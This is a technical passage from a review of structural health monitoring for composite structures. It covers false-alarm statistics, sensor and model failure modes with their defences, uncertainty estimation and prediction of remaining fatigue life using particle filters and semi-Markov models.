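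Builders can set the threshold without assuming a bell curve. One option is extreme value statistics, which describe only the largest readings from the undamaged structure. Another is Cantelli's inequality, which holds for scatter of any shape. It caps the chance of a reading *k* or more standard deviations above the mean at 1 / (1 + *k*²). But to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most one in 1,000, *k* must be 31.6, compared with 3.1 for a bell curve. In the example, the threshold would rise to about 3.2 and a90 to 110 mm.

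*Fault Detection under Uncertainty* (2026) used a Cantelli threshold on a benchmark wind farm with seven turbines. The false-alarm rate was only about 0.08%, but the detector missed three of nine faults. The faults included pitch and power sensor faults but no blade cracks. The simplified turbine model also contributed to the misses.

### Comparing thresholds with an ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of damage detected against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. A perfect monitor's curve reaches the top left corner, where it detects all damage with no false alarms, and guessing gives a diagonal line. Each row of the table above gives one point on the curve for 15 mm damage. Larger damage has a higher curve, so each damage size needs its own.

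Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AUC), which is the chance that a random reading from a damaged structure has a higher index than a random reading from a sound one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the example, the AUC for 15 mm damage is 0.999, but an index threshold of 0.5 detects only 38% of such damage. The AUC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates, including those no operator would accept. The share of damage detected at an acceptable false-alarm rate is more useful to an operator.

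### How many alarms are real

The false-alarm rate does not tell a technician how likely an alarm is to be real. That also depends on how common damage is. If *p* is the share of structures that are damaged, the share of alarms that are real is:

POD × *p* / (POD × *p* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *p*))

Among 100,000 structures, of which one in 1,000 is damaged, a monitor that detects 95% of damage and has a 2% false-alarm rate would raise 95 alarms for the 100 damaged structures and 1,998 for the 99,900 sound ones. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or about one in 22, would be real.

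Better detection would barely help, because even if the monitor detected all the damage, only one alarm in 21 would be real. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make nearly half of them real. Even without that reduction, an alarm is more likely to be real when damage is more likely, for example after a severe hailstorm. If one structure in 100 were damaged, about one alarm in three would be real.

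The absence of an alarm is more informative in this example. It lowers the probability that a structure is damaged from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000.

### Waiting for repeated alarms

An operator can reduce false alarms by acting only when several readings agree. If the errors are independent, each alarm in the example multiplies the odds of damage by 0.95 / 0.02, or 47.5. If one structure in 1,000 is damaged, the probability of damage is 4.5% after one alarm, 69% after two in a row and 99% after three. Requiring at least two alarms in three readings would reduce the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.12% and raise detection from 95% to 99.3%.

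Repeating a reading does not reduce false alarms if the same cause affects every reading. When cold weather triggers the first alarm, a second reading five minutes later will probably trigger another. The operator learns more by waiting for a different temperature or load, or by checking whether similar structures nearby have also raised alarms. Waiting is reasonable for damage that grows slowly, but after a suspected collision it could leave a badly weakened part in use.

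Software can also accumulate evidence without relying on a fixed count of alarms. Falcetelli and colleagues describe a method that tests whether a series of readings has departed from its earlier pattern. It can detect small, lasting changes, but it assumes that the sensors do not drift. *Quantifying the value of SHM for wind turbine blades* compared acting on a damage index threshold with acting on a probability of failure that the software updated after each reading. The updated probability was worth much more to the operator than the threshold with the least reliable of three sensor arrangements, and about the same with the most reliable.

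### False alarms on operating turbines

Published evidence from wind turbine blades in operation is limited. In *Active Vibration-based SHM System*, Tcherniak and Mølgaard fitted a blade with a plunger that struck it every few minutes and accelerometers that measured the resulting vibrations. In *Damage detection for wind turbine rotor blades using airborne sound*, Krause and Ostermann (2020) tested software for detecting damage from sound recorded by microphones inside the blade. In *Edge-Server Collaborative System for Real-Time and In-Depth Damage Detection*, Zhu and Sato mounted microphones on turbine towers to pick up the whistling that cracks and holes can cause.

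| Study | Turbines | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tcherniak and Mølgaard | One, 225 kW | 104 days, of which 11 preceded the artificial damage | 38 false alarms in 428 readings at one rotor speed |
| Krause and Ostermann | One, 3.4 MW | About a year | No false alarms |
| Zhu and Sato | 46, plus 24 at other sites | 64 recording days over about a year, plus six days at the other sites | AUC of 0.920, or 0.867 at the other sites |

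Tcherniak and Mølgaard analysed each rotor speed separately because vibrations at different speeds were not comparable. At 32 revolutions per minute, they trained a statistical model on the first 400 readings from the undamaged blade and set the threshold so that 1% of these exceeded it. Almost 9% of the next 428 readings exceeded it. At one reading every five minutes, that would be about 26 false alarms in a full day at this speed. The researchers suggest that the training data did not cover all operating conditions or that the equipment had drifted.

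Temperature clearly affected the false-alarm rate at the turbine's other operating speed, 43 revolutions per minute. A model trained on the first third of the sound readings, taken at 2–4°C, had a false-alarm rate of 48.6% on the rest, although its threshold was set for a rate of only 5%. The false alarms coincided with warmer and colder periods. Choosing the training readings at random from the whole period reduced the rate to 8.1%. That is probably too low an estimate for a new season, because many test readings were taken within minutes of a training reading.

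The monitor detected the damage. Technicians opened the trailing edge by 15 cm and later extended the opening to 30 and 45 cm. At 32 revolutions per minute, every reading exceeded the threshold. After they repaired the blade, the index fell but stayed above the threshold, because the repaired blade still differed from the original. An operator therefore has to record a new baseline after a repair, because until then an alarm is not a reliable sign of new damage.

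Krause and Ostermann's result is more encouraging, but one turbine over one year is a small sample. If false alarms occur at a constant rate, a year without any is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to three per turbine per year. A farm with 100 such turbines could therefore have up to 300 a year. Their software detected real damage in a separate fatigue test of a 34-metre blade. Lange, Hinrichs and Ostermann (2023), in *Localized damage detection in wind turbine rotor blades using airborne acoustic emissions*, also had no false alarms in more than 350 hours of blade fatigue tests, but a test rig lacks the weather and many of the noises of an operating turbine.

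Zhu and Sato's study covers many more turbines, but people labelled its recordings by marking whistling sounds in pictures of the audio. The AUC therefore measures how well the network recognises whistling, not how often an alarm leads inspectors to a damaged blade. The main recordings lasted 1,147 hours, or about 275,000 segments of 15 seconds. If all the blades had been undamaged, a false-alarm rate of 1% would have produced about 2,750 false alarms. Zhu and Sato recommend combining many sounds over time before deciding which turbine to inspect first.

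Commercial monitors are in much wider use. Weidmüller's *Condition Monitoring Services protect against major damage of offshore rotor blades* reports that about 5,900 turbines have the company's BLADEcontrol system. That figure does not show how many alarms were false, so a buyer needs the supplier's records of how many alarms the monitors raised, over how many turbine-years, and what inspectors found after each one.

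## How sensors and models fail, and the defences

The false alarms in the previous section came mostly from monitors with working equipment. Over years of service, transducers crack or come loose, and the model receives readings unlike its training data. Some of these failures are obvious. If a recorder stops responding, or a loose transducer triggers an alarm every morning, someone will investigate. Others are silent, and the monitor keeps reporting no damage whether or not there is any.

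Silent failures matter most when an operator has dropped the inspection. Suppose a monitor fails silently once in 50,000 flights on average, and the aircraft's life is also 50,000 flights. If technicians test the monitor at an inspection every 5,000 flights, it is out of action about 5% of the time. If nobody ever tests it, it is out of action for an average of 37% of the aircraft's life. More than a third of damage would then occur while the monitor was not working, and no inspection would find it later. To meet the FAA's limit for hidden failures, technicians would need to check this monitor at least every 50 flights.

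For each failure in the table below, a reviewer can ask how often it is likely to happen and how long it could go unnoticed. "Silence" means readings stop arriving.

| Failure | Effect | How it shows | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transducer comes loose | False alarm, sometimes missed damage | Its electrical response changes | Electrical check before each reading |
| Transducer cracks | False alarm or missed damage | Its electrical response changes shape | The same check, using the whole response curve |
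| Wire or connector breaks | Silence on some paths | Every path from one transducer goes dead | Regular test signal, overlapping paths |
| Glue or transducer ages | Gradual false alarms, or a weaker response to damage | Many transducers change slowly | Electrical checks at known temperatures, detection tests on aged sensors |
| Lightning strike | Silence or false alarms | Several channels change at once | Surge protection, inspection after a strike |
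| One blow harms structure and sensor | Missed damage | A transducer fails suddenly | Inspection around any sudden sensor failure |
| Damage type absent from training | Missed or misnamed damage | Often not at all | Tests that hold out whole damage types, a separate novelty detector |
| Repair or sensor replacement | False alarm, or missed damage if the new baseline contains damage | The index jumps after maintenance | Inspection first, then a new baseline |
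| Confident wrong answer | Missed damage, or a search in the wrong place | Not at all | Tests on unseen structures, refusal, consistency checks |
| Slow damage enters an updated baseline | Missed damage | Readings move away from the first baseline | Permanent copy of the first baseline |
| Software change | Missed damage or false alarm | Old and new versions disagree on stored readings | Comparison on stored readings, new detection test |
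| Tampering with data | Missed damage or false alarm | Often not at all | Signed raw data, restricted access |

Experiments back the rows on loose, cracked and ageing transducers. Several of the other rows rest mainly on engineering reasoning.

### Checking a transducer through its electrical response

A piezoelectric disc is also a capacitor, so a monitor can test it through the wires that carry its pulses. The equipment applies a small alternating voltage at many frequencies and measures the current. Away from the disc's resonances, the part of the response called the susceptance, *B*, is roughly:

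B = 2πfC, where C = επr²/h

Here *f* is the frequency, *C* the capacitance, ε the permittivity of the material, *r* the disc's radius and *h* its thickness. A plot of *B* against frequency is therefore nearly a straight line, with a slope proportional to the disc's area. If a tenth of the disc breaks off, the slope falls by about a tenth. If the disc comes loose, the slope rises, because the glue no longer restrains it. *Piezoelectric Active Sensor Self-Diagnostics using Electrical Admittance Measurements* (Park, Farrar and colleagues, 2006) proposed tracking the slope while the monitor is in use.

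The slope alone misses small cracks. *Failure Assessment of Piezoelectric Actuators and Sensors for Increased Reliability* (Mueller and Fritzen, 2018) describes a test on a carbon-fibre strip carrying a transducer sealed in a protective layer. As the strip was bent in steps, the transducer first cracked at 0.5% strain. The slope looked normal after 0.5% and 0.6% strain, and fell only slightly after 0.7%. Comparing the whole response curve with its baseline worked better. The index used for this, 1 − |r|, works like the correlation index for guided waves, and it clearly separated all three cracked states from the undamaged ones. Cracks change the transducer's stiffness and so shift its resonances, even when no piece is missing.

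Like the guided-wave version, this index ignores a proportional change in the whole curve, so a builder should track the slope as well.

Mueller and Fritzen also compared four fully bonded discs with four that had tape under about 20% of their area. The correlation index clearly separated the two groups, but the slopes differed little. On a plate with 16 discs, two of them glued over wax, they found both bad bonds by comparing each disc's curve with the others, without an earlier baseline. The method is therefore useful straight after installation, although a fault shared by the whole batch would not stand out.

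Temperature complicates these checks too. In another test, 32 hours at 130°C degraded a disc and its glue. The correlation index distinguished 42 later measurements from 26 healthy ones at 20–85°C, but selecting the right baseline required knowing the temperature. Once trained, a physical model of the disc, fitted to each response curve, distinguished them without temperature readings. Neither result covers the cold part of the −55 to 40°C range that *Machine Learning for Structural Health Monitoring of Aerospace Structures* gives for aircraft.

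Acoustic emission sensors need such a check even more, because a sensor that detects nothing may be working or broken. Reinhardt, Fernandes and colleagues, in *Self-Diagnosis of Acoustic Emission Sensors*, dropped a 24-gram steel ball on two sensors of different types, raising the height in steps from 150 to 850 mm. After each drop they compared nine features of the electrical response with those of 12 undamaged sensors of the same type. The first sensor's response changed after about 11 metres of cumulative drops, and the next drop shook its piezoelectric element loose, so the check gave little warning. The second sensor's response began to change at about 12 metres, and a standard laboratory test classified it as damaged at 13 metres. However, one undamaged sensor of the second type also gave unusually high values. None of the sensors was attached to a structure, and attaching them would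 alter the response.

A sensor check is useful only if it detects a fault before the fault corrupts the monitor's output. Mueller and Fritzen suggest measuring how high the structural damage index has risen by the time the check detects a faulty transducer with 90% probability, at 95% confidence. If the alarm threshold is 0.5 and the index has reached 0.3, the operator learns of the sensor fault before it causes a false alarm, but at 0.6 technicians are already inspecting an undamaged wing. In the torsion-box simulation by Ochoa and colleagues, detaching a quarter of a transducer disc disturbed the waves about as much as the disbond did, so a check that detects the fault only once half the disc is detached would be too late.

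### Losing a sensor

Broken wiring can cause a false alarm or hide damage, depending on how the software handles missing data. If the software treats the dead channel as a signal of zero, the difference from the baseline is as large as the baseline itself, and the damage index jumps. If it instead sets that path's damage index to zero, the path looks undamaged. The software should mark the path as missing, and the monitor should report how much of the structure it no longer covers.

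Overlapping paths can make up for a lost sensor. Yue and Aliabadi define the critical loss as the sensor failure that most reduces coverage at the most important damage location. They judged that the six paths left in their eight-sensor layout were enough, but they based this on calculated coverage and did not repeat the detection test with the sensor removed.

Fewer paths also mean more noise, because the software averages over the paths at each point. If the noise on each path is independent and equally strong, the scatter of this average is proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of paths. Going from 14 paths to six therefore increases the scatter by about 53%. Keeping the old threshold would make false alarms more frequent at that point, while raising it would cause the system to miss smaller damage.

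The builder can test the effect of losing a sensor without damaging more panels. The builder deletes every path that uses one sensor from the recorded readings, sets a new threshold from the remaining data on sound panels, and measures the probability of detection again. Repeating this for each sensor shows which loss matters most for each damage location. If the monitor fails the test without a particular sensor, the inspection it replaced should resume when that sensor is lost.

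### One event that harms structure and sensor

Redundancy helps less when the event that damages the structure also disables the nearest sensor. Bare piezoelectric discs are fragile. In tests by Mueller and Fritzen, one cracked after two blows of less than 0.2 joules each, from a 53.5-gram weight falling 350 mm. Yue and Aliabadi used 20 joules or more to damage their large panels. A direct hit on a disc that is hard enough to damage the laminate will therefore probably break the disc too, although most hits that break a disc will leave the laminate intact.

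If an impact disables a transducer, software that simply switches it off would discard the signal paths closest to the damage. It is safer to treat any sudden transducer failure as a possible impact and inspect the area. Slow ageing across many transducers does not call for the same response.

Lightning can burn a laminate and send a surge through a monitor's wiring. Rautureau, Bach and Dominguez, in *Airbus Strategy and Use Case for Airframe Structural Health Monitoring*, report that an ultrasonic sensor technology passed a test of lightning's indirect effects, along with temperature, humidity, altitude, vibration and shock tests. Airbus plans further lightning, vibration and shock tests that match conditions where the sensor is installed. The sensor monitors cracks in a metal frame of the A300, so passing the lightning test does not show how a monitor on a carbon-fibre skin would perform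 if a strike also delaminated the skin.

In the same programme, Airbus tests the effect of ageing by first measuring detection on cracked specimens, then exposing some of those specimens and their sensors to environmental and durability tests and checking for any loss of signal. Checking only that the sensors survive would not show how ageing affects detection. *Evaluation of Long-term Flight Data from On-board SMART Layers* (Janapati, Chung and colleagues, 2015) studied six years of data from piezoelectric sensors on a Black Hawk helicopter that flew through vibration, temperature cycles and heavy desert dust. A builder needs to know from such a trial what share of the transducers still worked at the end and what share of faults the self-check caught.

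### Repairs, new sensors and unfamiliar damage

Repairing a structure can cause a sudden distribution shift. The patch changes the structure's stiffness and thickness, so waves travel differently even if the repair is perfect. Recording a new baseline stops the resulting alarms, like those on Tcherniak and Mølgaard's repaired blade, but the system will then treat any damage that the repair missed as part of the sound structure. Technicians should therefore inspect the repaired area before they record the new baseline.

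Replacing one transducer has a smaller effect. In a network of 12 transducers where each pair forms one path, 11 of the 66 paths use the new transducer. The other 55 keep their old baselines. If their signals have not changed, that is evidence that the area they cover is still sound, and technicians can then record new baselines for the 11. A neural network that takes all 66 paths as one input still needs a new test, because the new transducer may change the network's output in ways that did not appear in the old data.

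A repair also makes some labelled data useless, since examples of damage from before the repair may no longer match the repaired structure. Transfer learning can help here, as it does between separate structures. *Physics-informed transfer learning for SHM via feature selection* (2025) transferred damage labels between two different helicopter blades in an experiment. It warns of negative transfer, in which knowledge from one structure makes the model worse on another, and uses physical knowledge to select measurements that respond to damage similarly on both. *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring* (2025) combines transfer with active learning, in which software picks the readings for which an engineer's label would help most. For a repaired wing, each label may require an ultrasonic scan.

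Damage of an unfamiliar type creates a different problem. A classifier usually converts its raw scores, *z*, into shares that add up to 100%:

share for class *i* = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

If a classifier's scores are 1 for "undamaged", 6 for "delamination" and 2 for "disbond", the softmax formula gives delamination a share of about 98%. The formula only compares the listed classes, so the figure can be just as high when the true cause is a burnt patch or a loose transducer. If unfamiliar damage resembles a sound structure more than it resembles either listed type of damage, the classifier can give "undamaged" an equally high share.

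To measure this risk, a builder should leave one whole damage type out of training and count how often the model still raises an alarm for it. Sharma and colleagues held out locations, which is a related test but not a substitute, because their damage was always the same kind of aluminium disc.

### Baselines and software that change

Operators update baselines to keep up with ageing glue and changing seasons. If the updates are automatic, slow damage can become part of the baseline. The monitor in the earlier examples has an index that averages 0.02 plus 0.03 for each millimetre of damage, and a threshold of 0.5. If a delamination grows by 1 mm a month, the average index against the original baseline reaches the threshold after 16 months. If the software replaces the baseline every month, each comparison contains only one month's growth and the index averages 0.05. After three years, the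 delamination is 36 mm long and the monitor has probably never raised an alarm.

The defence is to keep the first baseline and compare every reading with both it and the current one. Ageing transducers also move readings away from the first baseline, so if the readings have moved but the electrical self-check shows no change in the transducers, the structure needs an inspection. An operator should replace the first baseline only after such an inspection.

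Software changes that look harmless can have large effects. Sharma and colleagues divide the change on each path by the largest change in the training data, so that all values lie between 0 and 1. If a builder copied this method and added one training case with a change twice as large as any before, every index would halve. If the threshold stayed the same, the monitor would miss damage it had previously detected.

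Builders should therefore store raw signals, not just damage indices, and run every new version on them before release. This catches large errors but can't prove that detection is unchanged. If the old and new versions both detect all 80 independent damage cases in a test set, the new version could still miss up to 3.7% of such damage, at 95% confidence. The monitor in the earlier worked example had to catch 96% of serious damage, so it could miss only 4%. If an update changes any decision on damaged structures, the builder needs to find out why and repeat the detection test.

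### Tampering with data

Small changes to sensor readings can greatly change a model's output if someone tailors them to the model. For example, a model might add up 1,000 input values, each multiplied by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. Random errors of ±0.1 in the inputs mostly cancel, and typically change the output by about 0.03. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the sign of each error so that they all push the output in the same direction. This changes the output by 1.0, about 32 times as much, although each input changes by the same amount as before.

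Adversarial training defends a model against deliberately altered readings by adding such readings, with their correct labels, to the training data. *Enhancing robustness of data-driven SHM models* (2024) applies the method to structural monitoring. Adversarial training protects only against alterations similar to those used in training, not against cruder methods. Someone with access to the data could still replace today's readings with last month's, and someone with access to the settings could raise the threshold.

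Ordinary computer security is the better defence against both. The recorder can sign each raw reading with a cryptographic key so that later changes can be detected, and the operator can log every change to the settings. The monitor can also vary the frequency of its pulses unpredictably, so that an old recording will not match the new pulse. None of these measures helps if the attacker controls the recorder.

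### What uncertainty estimates can reveal

An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately for the same task. If each network, *m*, gives an estimate μₘ and a variance σₘ², the total variance is:

average of σₘ² + variance of the μₘ

The first term represents noise in the readings, and the second represents disagreement between the networks. Bayesian methods serve the same purpose by treating a network's weights as uncertain. They average predictions over all plausible weights, giving more influence to weights that fit the training data well. In practice, software approximates this average with a limited number of samples.

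Large disagreement between networks is a good reason to distrust an answer, but agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because networks that share the same training data can make the same mistake. Sharma and colleagues trained each of their networks three times from different random starting points. In the held-out corner, one type had an average error of 246.5 mm on a plate 500 mm wide, with a standard deviation of 0.3 mm between runs. Because that standard deviation covers only the average errors, the three runs may still have pointed to different places, but repeating the training clearly did not correct the error. The readings from the undamaged plate gave no warning either, since no network placed damage on the plate when there was none.

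Uncertainty bands have a similar weakness. In *Guided wave based health monitoring of composite wind turbine blades*, Pillai and Sikdar used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict how damage of up to 40 mm changes the speed and strength of guided waves. They added 95% uncertainty bands and interpreted narrower bands as a sign of greater confidence. Their repeated readings, taken from small glass-fibre blade samples under identical conditions, show that the measurements are repeatable, but not that the bands would widen enough for a new blade in cold weather. A builder can test that by counting how many results from blades not used in training fall inside the bands.

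**Conformal prediction** offers a guarantee that does not depend on the model being right. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses it to decide when to alert a pilot while keeping the miss rate below a chosen limit. The method takes scores from *N* past cases and sorts them from smallest to largest. For a new case:

Pr(new score ≤ *k*th smallest past score) ≥ *k* / (*N* + 1)

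To limit the miss rate to ε, the user sets *k* to (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. In a structural monitor, the score could be the negative of the damage index, measured on structures known to be damaged. With 24 damaged structures and a limit of 4%, *k* is 24, so the monitor raises an alarm when the index is at or above the lowest value among the 24.

This needs far fewer cases than the nearly 80 in the earlier example because its guarantee is weaker. The 4% is an average over the sets of 24 structures that the builder might have drawn. In about 8% of such sets, the resulting threshold would miss more than a tenth of damage. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) addresses this weakness of small datasets.

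The guarantee also assumes that the past and new cases are exchangeable, which means that any ordering of them is equally likely. Readings in service break this assumption because summer readings come before winter ones and glue ages irreversibly. Suppose a builder uses the method to limit false alarms to 5% in the example monitor, whose index on sound structures averages 0.02 with a scatter of 0.1. With plenty of data, the threshold is about 0.18. If cold weather then raises the average by 0.2, the new readings are no longer exchangeable with the past ones, and about 64% of sound readings trigger an alarm.

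### Refusing to answer

A monitor can also decline to classify a reading that lies too far from its training data. One common measure of distance is:

d² = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ**S**⁻¹(**x** − **μ**)

Here **x** is the new set of measurements, **μ** is the average of the training data and **S** describes how the measurements vary together. This distance captures readings that are unusual because one value is extreme or because two values that normally rise together have moved apart. It can still miss unfamiliar damage that barely changes the measurements.

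New damage can make a reading look unfamiliar, so a refusal must never count as a finding of no damage. The operator has to follow each refusal with another reading under different conditions or an inspection, which limits how often a monitor can refuse. In a fleet with 2,000 readings a day, refusing 1% would leave 20 cases a day for people to resolve. Raising the limit on *d* reduces that workload, but the model then gives results in more cases where it has little evidence.

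### Building physical limits into the model

Physical constraints rule out some wrong answers before training begins. In the method by Sharma and colleagues, swapping the two transducers of a path cannot change the result. The method picks a point on the straight line between each path's transducers, and its estimate is a weighted average of these points. The second network then shifts this estimate, as described earlier.

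In a test with two corners held out, the shift reduced the constrained network's average error from 92.5 to 37.2 mm. The error fell from 66 to 17 mm in one corner and from 120 to 57 mm in the other. The best standard network had an error of 174 mm, and RAPID, the conventional mapping method, had 106 mm. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single plate. The second network learned its predictions from data and does not solve the equations of wave motion, so it can also be wrong in unfamiliar areas. This may be why the shift made one area worse in the harder test.

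The constraints can also make a wrong answer look plausible. A weighted average of points between transducers always lies within the area they enclose, so damage outside that area gets a position inside it. The treatment of undamaged readings carries another risk. The network calculates a value *d* between 0 and 1 for whether damage is present, and its initial estimate is:

position = *d* × damage position + (1 − *d*) × (−0.5, −0.5)

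Positions are fractions of the plate's width, so (−0.5, −0.5), which stands for "no damage", lies well off the plate. Suppose the damage is at (0.6, 0.6) but *d* is only 0.5. The formula then gives (0.05, 0.05), a point near the plate's corner and almost 400 mm from the damage. Uncertainty about whether there is any damage therefore appears as a precise but false location. Sharma and colleagues do not report such a case, but a builder can prevent it by showing *d* separately and giving no position when it is close to 0.5.

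The mismatch between predicted and measured changes could be a further warning. If no position on the plate explains the readings, the cause may be a faulty transducer, several damaged areas or a new type of damage, and the monitor should not give a location. For future work, the researchers propose a similar check that would use the second network's uncertainty to decide whether to accept a shift. So far they have applied the shift only to readings they knew came from a damaged plate, whereas an operator in service would not know whether the plate was damaged.

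## Predicting remaining fatigue life

Even when a monitor correctly detects, locates and sizes a delamination, the operator may not know how long the structure can stay in use. Deciding this requires predicting the structure's remaining useful life, the number of load cycles or hours before it reaches a defined end of life. A technician can check a detection with one ultrasonic scan, but to check a life prediction, researchers have to load the structure until it fails, so each measured lifetime uses up one structure.

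### Why life is harder to predict than damage is to detect

Composite structures that look identical can have very different fatigue lives. In *Acoustic emission-based remaining useful life prognosis of aeronautical structures*, Galanopoulos, Milanoski and colleagues (2023) tested 13 single-stiffener carbon-fibre panels under repeated compression. Four of the panels had the same layup, took a 10-joule impact at the same point and carried the same load. They lasted 110,100, 368,600, 511,000 and 756,200 cycles. Predicting the average life for all four would overestimate the weakest panel's life by a factor of about four. One reason for the variation is that impacts of the same energy do not always cause the same internal damage.

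Damage can also stay stable for a long time and then grow quickly. Galanopoulos, Fytsilis and colleagues tested three larger panels with five stiffeners each in *A data driven methodology for upscaling remaining useful life predictions* (2023). On two of them, the damage indicator stayed almost constant for thousands of cycles late in life, possibly because the impact damage had stopped growing. A model that extended the recent trend would have predicted an almost unlimited life.

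Remaining fatigue life also depends on future loads, which a monitoring system cannot measure in advance. For example, if damage grew in proportion to the tenth power of the load, moving an aircraft to a route with 10% higher loads would make damage grow 2.6 times as fast. A predicted 10,000 flights would become about 3,900.

Accidental impacts add further uncertainty. *Robust prognostics of impacted composite structures using an adaptive hidden semi-Markov model* (Salinas-Camus, Galanopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 22 glass-fibre coupons with a central hole. Eleven without impacts lasted 61,000–131,000 cycles. The other 11, which took one to three impacts during the test, lasted 23,000–104,500. The longest-lasting impacted coupon outlasted eight of those without impacts, perhaps because the impact redistributed stress around the hole. A model therefore cannot just subtract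 a fixed number of cycles after an impact.

### Updating a growth equation with a particle filter

A particle filter combines an equation for damage growth with the monitor's readings. Each particle is one guess at the current damage size and growth rate. The software works as follows:

1. It creates thousands of particles that cover the plausible sizes and rates.
2. It uses the growth equation to calculate how large the damage would be in each particle at the next reading.
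3. It gives each particle a weight proportional to exp(−(reading − predicted size)² / 2σ²), where σ is the standard error of the monitor's size estimate.
4. It copies particles with high weights, drops those with low weights and adds small random changes to the copies.
5. It runs the remaining particles forward until the damage in each reaches the critical damage size. The spread of these times gives the predicted life and its uncertainty.

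This example uses only three particles. The delamination starts at 20 mm long, and the critical damage size is 40 mm. After 1,000 flights, the monitor estimates a length of 22.5 mm, with a standard error of 1 mm.

| Growth per 1,000 flights | Predicted size at the reading | Weight | Flights left until 40 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 mm | 21% | 13,200 |
| 10% | 22 mm | 58% | 6,300 |
| 20% | 24 mm | 21% | 2,800 |

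The weighted average predicted life is about 7,000 flights, but the two faster particles, which together have 79% of the weight, reach the critical size before then. An operator who scheduled the repair for that average would probably be too late.

This method needs fewer run-to-failure tests than a purely statistical model because its equation already describes how damage grows. Finding the right equation for a laminate is difficult, however, because several kinds of damage interact. Galanopoulos, Fytsilis and colleagues describe a filter by Corbetta and colleagues that tracks several damage mechanisms at once with a modified Paris law. Corbetta's team validated it on notched carbon-fibre coupons in tension, which are much simpler than a stiffened wing skin. The filter also needs an estimate of a physical quantity, such as size or stiffness, with a known error, so a damage index alone is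 not enough.

### Hidden Markov models of damage states

Without a reliable growth equation, researchers can divide a structure's life into a few damage states that they don't observe directly. *An adaptive probabilistic data-driven methodology for prognosis of the fatigue life* (Eleftheroglou, Zarouchas and Benedictus, 2020) uses four states. Every specimen starts in state 1, passes through states 2 and 3, and fails on reaching state 4.

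The model contains a table with the probability of each possible reading in each state. It also describes how long each state lasts, in this case with a Weibull distribution:

chance that a state lasts longer than *t* = exp(−(*t*/*b*)^*k*)

A larger *b* means the state lasts longer. If *k* is above 1, the state becomes more likely to end the longer it has lasted. Simple hidden Markov models in effect fix *k* at 1, so in these models a specimen that has spent months in a state is no more likely to leave it than one that has just entered it. Models without this restriction are called hidden semi-Markov models.

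During training, software adjusts the table and the distributions to make the readings from failed specimens as probable as possible. In use, it finds the most likely current state from the readings so far. It then calculates the remaining life as the time left in that state plus the expected length of every later state.

The 2020 study added a correction for specimens that age unusually fast or slowly. The researchers loaded 11 carbon-fibre coupons in tension at ten cycles per second and recorded acoustic emission. They trained the model on eight coupons and tested it on the other three, which received a 6-joule impact during loading. In the trained model, the first three states last about 294,000, 243,000 and 202,000 cycles on average. One test coupon left the first state after only 120,000 cycles.

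Without the correction, the model predicts another 445,000 cycles. The adaptive version assumes that the later states will be shorter in the same proportion, so it multiplies this figure by 120,000/294,000, or 0.41, which gives about 182,000 cycles. The coupon lasted another 260,000. The correction therefore replaces an estimate 185,000 cycles too long with one 78,000 too short, which is a smaller and safer error.

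However, the model could not have made this prediction during the test. Its input was the total acoustic energy recorded so far, and one coupon failed at a total that the others reached about halfway through their lives. The researchers divided each coupon's history by its final value to give all coupons a common end point, but that value is unknown until the coupon breaks. They acknowledge that this prevents real-time use. The correction also assumes a single event that changes all later states in proportion, and an impact severe enough to make a structure skip a state would violate that assumption.

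### Testing on damage absent from the training data

Salinas-Camus and colleagues tried a similar correction on their glass-fibre coupons, using an acoustic-emission indicator that needs only early readings as its reference. They trained the model on the 11 coupons without impacts and tested it on the 11 with impacts. They also trained a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a neural network that carries forward information from earlier readings. They labelled each training reading with the number of cycles the coupon had left.

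| Result on the impacted coupons | Adaptive semi-Markov model | LSTM network |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error, whole life | 17,900 cycles | 23,500 cycles |
| Root-mean-square error, second half of life | 12,000 cycles | 20,200 cycles |
| Share of readings at which the 95% interval contained the true life | 79% | 17% |

The adaptive model did better, but its 95% interval contained the true life at only 79% of readings. The misses were concentrated in a few coupons. Two of these lasted only 23,500 and 32,500 cycles, while every training coupon had lasted at least 61,000. For these two, the intervals contained the true life at 10% and 20% of readings, respectively.

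The model dangerously overestimated the remaining life of the second of these coupons. In the second half of the coupon's life, the root-mean-square error was about 48,000 cycles, although at most 16,250 cycles remained. An underestimate cannot be off by more than the remaining life, so errors this large must be overestimates. The average over all 11 coupons does not reveal this failure, although this coupon was one of those for which a warning mattered most.

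Conditions in the experiment were also easier than in service because the researchers removed the acoustic sensors before each impact and reattached them afterwards, so no impact could break a sensor.

### Results on stiffened panels

*Similarity learning hidden semi-Markov model for adaptive prognostics of composite structures* (Eleftheroglou, Galanopoulos and Loutas, 2024) reports compression fatigue tests on 14 carbon-fibre panels, each 300 by 165 mm with one stiffener. Every panel had received an impact or an artificial disbond before the test. Some were loaded at a constant level and others at varying or random levels, and they lasted from 133,000 to 1.58 million cycles. Ten fibre Bragg gratings along the stiffener measured strain.

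A search program combined several strain measures into one indicator that would rise steadily and end at nearly the same value on every panel. The researchers scored the second property, called prognosability, as:

exp(−standard deviation of the final values / average change from start to failure)

This score equals 1 if every panel fails at exactly the same indicator value. A low score means the indicator does not show how close a panel is to failure.

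The new model compares the panel's readings with those from 11 training panels, then re-estimates its settings, giving more weight to the most similar panels. The table gives averages across the three test panels for the new model, an ordinary semi-Markov model and Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that fits a flexible curve with an uncertainty band.

| Model | Average error | Average width of the 95% interval | Share of readings at which it contained the true life |
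|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 232,500 cycles | 1,675,500 cycles | 100% |
| Ordinary semi-Markov | 97,400 cycles | 129,100 cycles | 61% |
| With similarity weighting | 40,500 cycles | 126,600 cycles | 100% |

The Gaussian process achieved full coverage because its interval was wider than the longest life of any panel in the programme, which also made the interval useless for planning. The ordinary semi-Markov model's interval was too narrow on one long-lived panel, where it contained the true life at only 3% of readings.

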